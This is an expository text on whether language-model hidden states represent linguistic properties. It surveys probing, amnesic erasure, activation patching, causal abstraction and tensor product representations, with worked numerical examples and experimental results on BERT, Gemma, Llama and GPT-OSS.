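Philosophers have tried to say what a hidden state needs, beyond being decodable, to count as a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria and a way to test each one:

- **Information.** The hidden states carry information about the property. A successful probe is enough to show this.
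- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** A hidden state can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Testing for use requires an intervention $a$ that makes the property harder to read and leaves everything else alone. Nobody knows how the later layers read a hidden state, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. For every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the property $Z$, the intervention must increase the uncertainty $H$ of its predictions, and for every other property $Y$, the predictions should stay nearly the same:

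$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big), \qquad D\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the intervention. Controlling for every other property is impossible, so Harding treats this as an ideal that experiments can approach more or less closely.

An intervention shows that a model uses a piece of information only if the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If an intervention on the subject's number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If it changes the output to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the model still treats the subject as singular, so the intervention must have disturbed something else.

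The network that ignores $h_1$ meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion. The noun-position example is harder because the same number carries information about both position and agency, and no intervention can change one without the other. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated, it may be indeterminate which one a state represents. Here, passive sentences can settle which one it is. If later layers treat the first noun of a passive as the agent, the state indicates position and those layers are misusing it as a guide to agency.

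The third criterion exists because people want to explain a model's errors as well as its successes. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone attributes the error to BERT misrepresenting "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would change the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leave other properties alone, and check whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

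Two papers dispute parts of Harding's account. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the criteria apply only relative to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also leaves out the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for its own purposes, because testing for use already includes switching a model's internal truth values and checking whether its answers get worse. Neither objection changes the main point that a successful probe meets only the first criterion.

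Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) sets a different standard, based on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure in the system that causes its behaviour, but is not written down there. This is more than conforming to the rule, which only requires outputs that fit it, and less than explicit knowledge, which requires the rule to be written down somewhere inside the system.

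Davies's main condition is causal systematicity, which requires a single internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", to handle all inputs that follow the same pattern. A network could produce "bats chase", "keys open" and "dogs bark" by memorising each combination separately or by using one mechanism for all plural subjects. The outputs would be the same either way, but only in the second case would changing one mechanism affect all three verbs.

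Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. He required inputs of the same type to share a feature that sends them to the same mechanism, but in these networks the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together, as they are in language models. A probe can measure closeness, but whether nearby patterns pass through the same mechanism is a causal question. Budding's evidence comes from experiments that edited facts in a model, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and she calls it preliminary. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of subject–verb agreement, researchers would have to find one internal change that alters the verb after "bats", "keys" and plural subjects in general without changing the rest of the sentence.

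## Testing use by changing hidden states

Testing Harding's second criterion, use, requires an intervention. Researchers run a sentence through the model, change a hidden state partway and run the remaining layers on the result. For example, after "The bats near the cave", changing the encoding of the subject's number from plural to singular should change the predicted verb from "chase" to "chases" without affecting its tense.

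Researchers commonly change hidden states in three ways. Erasure removes the trace of the property, activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from another sentence, and steering adds a vector that pushes the state towards a chosen value. Damage after erasure can have other causes. Patching or steering gives stronger evidence that the model uses the property if the output follows the new value, because random damage rarely turns a plural verb into the matching singular.

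### Removing a direction

A linear probe's score for a label depends only on how far the hidden state $h$ extends along the probe's weights $w$. Subtracting that part gives

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{|w|^2}\,w.$$

The result is perpendicular to $w$, so the probe now gives every hidden state the same score. This step is called a projection.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and lie near (3, 1) for plural subjects and (−1, −1) for singular ones. A probe with weights (1, 1) scores them 4 and −2. For the plural state, $h\cdot w = 4$ and $|w|^2 = 2$, so the projection subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). The singular state moves to (0, 0). The old probe now scores both points 0, but a new one with weights (1, −1) scores them 2 and 0, so the subject's number is still decodable. The first probe had found one direction that separates the two groups, but they also differed in another.

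A second projection, along (1, −1), moves both states to (0, 0), so neither the subject's number nor anything else can be decoded from them. If the two coordinates also encoded tense, the projection has removed that too, and either loss could explain a drop in the model's accuracy.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased linguistic properties from the last layer's hidden states in the smaller BERT, just before the model turns them into word probabilities. They then measured how well it could still predict words. To erase a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out its directions, and repeats both steps on what is left. They stopped when a new probe did no more than one point better than always guessing the most frequent label.

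The experiment includes two controls. The first removes random directions from the hidden states, as many as were removed to erase the property. If this does as much damage as erasing the property, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second control restores the property by attaching a code for the correct label to each damaged hidden state and retraining the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property explains the damage.

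The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after random removal (%) | Words correct after erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
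| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase from BERT's last layer with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Erasing this information from that layer slightly improved BERT's predictions, so the output step did not depend on it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the damage done by erasure (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, so the phrase-start result is more convincing.

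Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT on predicting masked words, a task it was trained on. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". These replacements are better evidence than the overall drop that BERT uses part-of-speech information, because a model without it should choose words of the wrong kind.

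Erasing a property from an earlier layer doesn't always keep it out of later ones. When the words weren't masked, erasing parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers may have recomputed the parts of speech from other information, or recovered them from a nonlinear trace that the projections had missed. When the words were masked, later probes were 33% to 42% accurate after erasure at layer 2, compared with 32% for guessing. Erasure around layer 3 was also among the most damaging to the prediction of masked words, although probes identified parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

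### More precise removal

Removing 738 directions from 768-dimensional hidden states destroys most of their content. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties with two methods that remove far less.

Mean projection finds the directions to remove without training a probe. For each label, it subtracts the average hidden state of all other words from the average for words with that label, then removes the resulting direction. In the two-number example, this direction is (3, 1) − (−1, −1) = (4, 2). A single projection moves both states to (0.2, −0.4) and keeps any information in the perpendicular direction. LEACE also calculates its directions from the labels, and is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

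The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly. The figures in brackets are for the same number of random directions.

| Method | Type of dependency link | Part of speech, 45 labels | Part of speech, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
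| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasing dependency links or the 45 parts of speech. By the original study's rule, this version of the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection does give such evidence. It removed 41 directions for dependency links, while INLP removed 779 (more than the number of dimensions, because the directions overlap). Removing the 41 directions chosen by mean projection lowered the score by about 15 points, while removing 41 random directions had little effect.

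The original conclusion that BERT uses these properties therefore holds, but most of the 87-point drop for dependency links came from unintended damage to other information. The ranking of the properties also changed, and the 45 parts of speech now matter more than dependency links. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking properties by the size of the drop, because the method removed a different number of directions for each one.

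Restoring the correct labels raised accuracy on dependency links to 96.8% after mean projection but only 87.1% after INLP, which supports the new methods. Accuracy can exceed the original 94.1% because this control also retrains the output step. The control matters more now that so few directions are removed. Hidden states probably vary more along the directions between label averages than along random ones, so removing the directions between averages could do more damage even if BERT ignored the labels.

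### Brackets: a task with a known structure

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The requirements of this task are clear, whereas nobody knows exactly what BERT needs to predict a word. A closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The depth is the number of open brackets, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example above. Distance is again the number of links between two items, here in the tree that describes the nesting.

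Probes could decode all three properties to some extent. They identified the top of the stack perfectly, and their predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. At each closing bracket, the second layer's attention head put at least 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket.

Sharma and colleagues then measured how often the model still chose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back.

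| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth direction | 0 |
| Remove two distance directions | 0 |
| Remove two random directions | −20 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −97 |
| Block attention to a random position | −1 |

The model clearly depends on attention to the matching bracket. The results for depth and distance are harder to interpret, partly because the researchers measured the choice between ")" and "]", which requires knowing the top of the stack but not the depth. Depth determines whether the string may end and, because the training strings had a maximum depth, whether another bracket may open. A model could use depth for these decisions and still show no effect on this test.

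The probes also read the last layer, after the model has applied attention. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine the second layer's attention weights, the weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that these directions help control attention, so calling the information unused would be wrong.

Even the top of the stack looked unimportant when its probe direction was removed from the hidden state. But the model must get the type of closing bracket from the hidden state at that position, so the removal probably missed some of the information about the top of the stack. A small effect from erasure is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property.

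Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple English sentences with up to three attractors between the subject and the verb. Four transformers chose the right verb form over 99% of the time. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance. The fourth also used its first layer and failed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

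### Flipping the number of a verb

The clearest evidence of use in a full-sized language model comes from subject–verb agreement. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2B on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural ("executive" or "executives"). A relative clause separated the subject from the verb. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one sentence into the other and checked whether the model's preference for "has" or "have" changed.

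One head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its output differed between singular and plural subjects mainly along a single direction. A unit in the feed-forward block of the same layer responds to this output. Its value is positive for plural subjects, which makes "are" and "were" more likely, and negative for singular subjects, which makes "is" and "has" more likely.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then used the direction they had found in English to steer the model in Spanish. Adding it after a singular Spanish subject made a plural verb more likely than a singular one, and subtracting it after a plural subject did the reverse. The other likely next words mostly stayed the same, so the test came close to the ideal of changing only the verb's number.

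They found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering in either direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but reversed it only for plural subjects. The study covered one family of models and two related languages.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the search to 29 languages and five families of models. They also copied the output of one head at a time, from a prompt with one pronoun to a prompt with another. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the ending that fits the first pronoun minus its score for the ending that fits the second. They calculated how much of the difference each head restored:

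$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 for the first prompt, −2 for the second and 1 after copying, the head restores half of the difference.

Within each model, similar heads mattered in languages whose verbs change with the subject. The overlap with languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not change, was much smaller. English was in between, and closer to the first group for forms such as "she walks", where the ending depends on the subject. The models therefore seem to reuse part of the same mechanism for agreement in different languages. But the prompts named a verb and asked for its present-tense form after a given pronoun, so the models did not have to find the subject in a sentence. Gidi and colleagues accept that the results may not apply to ordinary text.

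### Grammatical features across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to break the middle layer's hidden states into features, and trained probes for each property in up to 23 languages. For each probe, they identified the 32 features that most influenced its predictions. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

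Removing all features shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. This shows that the probes, but not necessarily Llama itself, depend on shared features.

In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model's own output. They set a single feature, such as the one for plural nouns, to an artificial value while Llama translated short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They then gave the finished translations to an unmodified Llama and used the probes to check whether the intended property had changed. This is a stricter test than reading the altered hidden state, because the change has to appear in the text. For many properties, changing one feature was often enough and usually left the other properties the same, but for some it was often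 not enough.

They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote.

### Unnatural states and backup routes

To change the translations, Brinkmann and colleagues often had to set features to values outside the range they observed in ordinary text. They tuned these values for each property and language, and extreme values could make the model repeat the same token indefinitely. Such a failure provides little evidence about whether the model uses the feature. Even a successful change may show only how the later layers respond to a hidden state they would never normally receive.

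Activation patching reduces this problem by swapping in values from real sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this kind of swap an interchange intervention and note that it uses only values the model produces for actual inputs. However, a hidden state that takes its grammatical number from one sentence and everything else from another might not match any possible sentence.

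Backup routes cause the opposite error by making a property that the model uses look unimportant. If a model carries the subject's number through two attention heads and either one is enough, removing only one head will have no effect. This happened in the agreement model that used both of its layers. Researchers can block several routes together, but they first have to find them.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

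Some researchers use a framework called causal abstraction to test a whole algorithm instead of a single property. They match each intermediate step of a proposed algorithm to part of a network's hidden states, swap that part's values between two inputs, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Because a step may be spread over many units, a learned function called an alignment map first transforms the hidden state so that each step has its own set of numbers.

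The result depends on how flexible this map is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network that solves the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that each possible answer can be produced by at least one hidden state. A sufficiently flexible map can then carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from its hidden state and sending it to a state that gives the required answer.

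They also showed this in practice with a language task in which a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the answer is "Juana". With flexible maps, the proposed algorithm passed 100% of the swap tests on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Powerful probes raise the same problem.

Testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose at least some false matches. Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on some names failed on new ones. Linear maps were also more informative than nonlinear ones. They came close to a perfect match only in the trained model, and the match improved roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps, and models may encode some information nonlinearly.

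Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an older philosophical debate about when a physical system carries out a computation. If any mapping between the system's states and the computation's states counts, then almost any system carries out almost any computation. They defend causal abstraction but accept that it needs limits on which mappings count, and argue that researchers should approach this question through generalisation and prediction.

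Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number.

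Suppose the hidden state is $(g, n)$. The model chooses a singular verb when $n$ is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. It does not use $g$, which is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (2, −1). If we replace only the "man" state's component along (1, 1) with the "woman" state's, the result is (0, 1), and the model switches from "is" to "are". Because (1, 1) combines both units, the swap makes the gender difference in $g$ change $n$, even though $g$ does not affect $n$ in the model itself.

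Sutter and colleagues found such false features in trained models, both for agreement and for two-digit addition. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion that relied on a direction with no effect in normal use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction does not necessarily make an intervention wrong. In Sutter and colleagues' examples, however, the intervention joins two concepts that the model represents separately.

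*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out a related limitation. A network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions, but this agreement doesn't settle where the network represents each step of the algorithm.

Tracing a signal from its source to its effect gives some protection against these errors. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the number direction in the normal output of an attention head, without training a map to produce the verb they wanted. They then found a unit that responds to that output and changes the verb. In the example of the unused gender unit, the same check would fail because no later part of the model uses the unit.

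## Whether hidden states contain symbol structures

Most interventions described so far changed one property at a time, such as the number of a subject. A symbolic description of a sentence also ties each element to a position, which distinguishes "The bats chase the climber" from "The climber chases the bats". If hidden states contain symbol structures, they must encode this difference in a way that works for any noun.

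Binding ties an element, called the filler, to its position, called its structural role. Structural roles can be grammatical positions such as "subject" or places in a list such as "third", so they are not the same as semantic roles such as agent and patient.

### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed about whether networks could do this at all. Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units, while classical theorists modelled it as a system that applies rules to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the classical side with an argument from what they called systematicity:

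1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only good explanation is that the two thoughts are made of the same parts, arranged differently.
3. The representations in a connectionist network are not made of parts in an arrangement.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level at which it represents the world.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing speaking a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn any line of a phrase book without the rest, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Any native speaker who can say one can also say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also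 be able to learn the reverse, though they accept that this is an empirical bet.

A connectionist could try to avoid the third premise by giving the network one feature for "John as agent" and another for "the girl as patient". With enough such features, it could represent both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the names of these features are misleading. If each feature is a separate unit of meaning, "John as agent" is no more closely related to "John as patient" than to "has a handle". A network could have one without the other, so this design doesn't explain why people always have both.

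The argument allows for a network that implements a classical system, much as computer chips implement a program. But connectionism would then describe the hardware, and the classical theory would still describe the mind. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, presents this as a dilemma for connectionists, who either can't explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the theory they wanted to replace.

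According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, critics mostly argued either that people are less systematic than the first premise requires or that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky attacked the third premise by showing how a vector could have parts in an arrangement.

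### Why addition fails

Suppose a network represents "bats" as (1, 2) and "climber" as (3, 1). The simplest way to represent both at once is to add the vectors:

$$(1,2) + (3,1) = (4,3).$$

Adding the vectors for two nouns gives the same sum regardless of which one chases the other. Adding a vector for each position doesn't help, because the sum still doesn't record which noun is in which position. For example, if the noun vectors sum to (4, 3), "subject" is (1, 1) and "object" is (1, −1), then all four vectors sum to (6, 3) whichever noun is the subject.

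Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, therefore multiplied each filler by its role before adding the results. The tensor product of two vectors, written $f \otimes r$, contains every number in $f$ multiplied by every number in $r$. For the first sentence, this gives two matrices:

$$\text{bats}\otimes\text{subject} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{climber}\otimes\text{object} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

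Their sum is the tensor product representation of the sentence, leaving out the verb:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the climber chases the bats, the rows are (4, 2) and (3, −1) instead. The first column is (4, 3) in both cases because it is the sum of the two nouns' vectors. The second column is the subject's vector minus the object's, so it changes sign when the nouns swap positions.

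Multiplying each row of $M$ by (½, ½) and adding the products within each row shows who is doing the chasing. The first row gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and the second gives 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "bats". Using (½, −½) instead gives (3, 1), the vector for "climber".

This works because (½, ½) has a product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. In general, if $u_k$ has a product of 1 with role $r_k$ and 0 with every other role, then

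$$\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big)u_k = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i\cdot u_k) = f_k.$$

Smolensky proved that such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a role for the verb would require a third number in each vector.

A simpler method multiplies by the role vector itself and then rescales the result. It is exact if the roles are perpendicular, as they are here. Otherwise, the more similar two roles are, the more their fillers interfere. For example, if the object role were (1, 0), looking up the subject this way would return "bats" plus half of "climber".

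Smolensky showed that most earlier schemes were special cases of the tensor product representation. If "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), for example, each noun gets its own column of the matrix, as in the 1986 networks that set aside a block of units for each role. With other role vectors, every unit can help represent every noun, so the representation is fully distributed, but its structure can still be recovered.

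### Does this answer the argument?

Smolensky writes that the work on tensor products began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It shows that their third premise isn't true of all possible networks. A network that uses tensor products to represent "The bats chase the climber" already has every vector it needs to represent "The climber chases the bats".

He did not accept that this made the network a mere implementation of a symbolic program. He thought such an implementation would be as brittle as the program itself. In his view, the network should process its patterns by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, even if those patterns can be usefully described in symbols.

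Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still unconvinced. One point of dispute was whether a tensor product really contains its parts. Fodor and his allies stressed that each part of a classical representation has its own effects, and they denied that Smolensky's vectors have such parts. No single entry in $M$ belongs to "bats" alone. But if a trained network used vectors like $M$, researchers could subtract the part for "bats as subject", add the part for another noun as subject, and check whether the network behaved as if the subject had changed.

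### Fitting tensor products to a trained network

In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported experiments of this kind on networks that nobody had designed to use tensor products. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of fillers and a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each filler its structural role.
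2. They fit a vector for every filler and role, along with a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, so that the following expression comes as close as possible to the network's real hidden states:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

3. They put the fitted vectors into the network in place of its own, and check whether it still gives the right answers on new inputs.

The matrix $W$ turns the table of products into a vector of the right length, and allows for the network using a rotated or stretched form of the same layout. A probe can succeed by reading a small part of a hidden state, whereas DISCOVER has to rebuild enough of that state for the rest of the network to work.

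McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small networks that copied or rearranged lists of up to six letters. For a network that reversed lists, a scheme that gave each letter its position from both ends produced at least 99.98% correct answers in each of ten training runs. In Q M Z C, for example, M is second from the left and third from the right. Counting only from the left worked poorly, although it would have been a reasonable way to store a list. A scheme based on each letter's neighbours also did worse, even though it had 729 possible roles and the two-ended scheme had 21, so extra roles alone don't guarantee a good fit.

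The method's results also reflected what the task required. When the networks had learned to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant, a scheme with no positions fit reasonably well.

### Full stops in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. They gave each model lists of nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and sentences with more varied syntax. They analysed the hidden state of the final full stop.

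A language model doesn't normally reconstruct a sentence from the hidden state at its full stop, so the researchers trained a separate transformer to do this from that vector alone. They then gave this decoder DISCOVER's fitted vectors instead. It reconstructed every simple sentence correctly from either kind of vector.

For the more varied sentences, one role scheme gave each word its position from both ends of the sentence, and another gave it a syntactic position, defined by the types of dependency link on the path from the word to the root. The word-order scheme fit the full-stop vectors much better, so these vectors seem to record mainly which word came where, and less of the sentence's syntactic structure.

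These tests show that the full-stop vectors have a regular layout that a trained decoder can use. They don't show that the seven models use it, because the decoder was a new network. To test whether a model uses the layout, McCoy and colleagues ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS alone.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

They chose six tasks that a simple program could solve:

- working out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3
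- finding a conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting what a short piece of Python code returns
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes/no question

GPT-OSS got 76% of the logic problems right, 94% of the passives, and over 96% of the examples in each of the other tasks. The researchers then replaced its hidden states for the input with fitted vectors at every layer, keeping only the hidden states for the parts of the prompt that were the same in every example. GPT-OSS therefore had to write its answers from the fitted vectors.

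The best role scheme treated each token's hidden state as a record of that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at "poet" would contain all five words. The role for "spy" in that state would combine the position of "spy" (subject noun) with that of "poet" (object noun), since an earlier word may affect each later word differently. With this scheme, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

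Schemes in which each hidden state recorded only its own token did worse. A scheme based on word order also did worse, although its results were still reasonably good. GPT-OSS's hidden states therefore combine information from several words, and task-specific positions such as "subject noun" describe the combination better than word order does.

### Editing one part of a structure

If a hidden state is a sum of filler–role products, it should be possible to change one product and leave the others alone. Suppose "dog" is (0, 2). To turn "The bats chase the climber" into "The bats chase the dog", subtract climber ⊗ object from $M$ and add dog ⊗ object:

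$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the result by (½, ½) still gives "bats", but multiplying it by (½, −½) now gives "dog". McCoy and colleagues made edits like this to GPT-OSS's real hidden states, using products from the fitted model for the subtraction and addition.

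| Edit | Intended result (%) |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8 |
| Change which function a piece of code calls | 95 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |

Across all 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS's output changed as intended 90.3% of the time. Most of the edits in the table did better than that, so some of the others must have been less reliable. The output followed the new structure, which is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses the information. The edits also weaken the objection that parts of a sum can't have effects of their own.

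Structure was less localised than word identity. When the researchers changed only the edited word's hidden states, replacing one word with another usually still worked almost as well. Moving a word to a new structural position worked much less often, so later tokens must also carry information about where the word belongs.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether moving words around worked only because the edits changed information about word order. On the passive and tense tasks, they compared edits that respected sentence structure with edits that respected only linear order. Only the structural edits were accurate. GPT-OSS therefore relies on more than word order in these tasks, even though word order gave the better fit for full stops.

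### Combinations that the fit has never seen

The close fit could also mean that DISCOVER found a separate vector for each combination, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object", and that these vectors have nothing in common. They would then be the unrelated features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the data when they fitted the tensor products. For example, the data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, and the fitted model would then have to construct the vector for "scientist" as a subject. It can do this only if the network represents "scientist" and "subject" similarly across combinations.

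They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose the fitted model has never seen A first, C third or D fourth. The baseline assumes that it can place M, Q and W correctly and knows which three letters are left, but has to guess where they go. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to put three letters in three gaps, so it is right one time in six. With $n$ unseen combinations, the baseline is

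$$\frac{1}{n!}.$$

The probability of placing all the remaining letters correctly by guessing is 100% for one unseen combination, 50% for two, 17% for three and about 4% for four. A test with one unseen combination is therefore uninformative, because only one place is left for the last letter.

With several unseen combinations, DISCOVER scored well above the baseline on the full-stop vectors of all seven language models and on all six of GPT-OSS's tasks except arithmetic. The researchers also checked the test on networks whose structure they already knew. It succeeded on those that bound fillers to roles systematically and failed on the others.

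This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Dawlah and colleagues, whose probes could not identify who did what from a sentence's last vector when the pair of nouns was new. But they had balanced each noun's semantic role against its position, while the sentences in this full-stop test all had the same word order. The last vector could have a general way of binding nouns to "second word" but not to "agent".

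The test also doesn't show that the networks themselves can handle new combinations, because McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations from the fitted model, not from the training of the network it was imitating. Other studies have found that networks often fail on new combinations. For instance, networks that had encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop a systematic layout only for combinations they have met in training. If so, the layout would not explain systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, which is about why anyone who can understand one arrangement can understand the other.

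### What the analysts supply

McCoy and colleagues' formula requires each word's structural role as an input, although they describe it as a replacement for the whole process by which a network produces its representations. In the GPT-OSS experiments, a parsing procedure written by the researchers supplied these roles as labels, such as "adjective modifying the object". The results show how the hidden states are organised, but not how GPT-OSS determines that a word modifies the object or derives a syllogism's conclusion from its premises.

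Choosing the roles in advance also gives the researchers some freedom to find what they expect. This is less of a problem with DISCOVER than with alignment maps flexible enough to make any algorithm fit any network, because DISCOVER can only multiply fillers by roles, add the products and apply one linear map. Several reasonable role schemes failed, so a good fit was not guaranteed.

A good fit doesn't show that the network makes every distinction in the role scheme. If a network recorded only positions from the left, a scheme that used positions from both ends could fit it perfectly by ignoring the position from the right. A good fit also doesn't show that the network uses tensor products in particular. McCoy and colleagues accept that their results support all the major proposals for encoding symbol structures in vectors, since these are all special cases of their formula.

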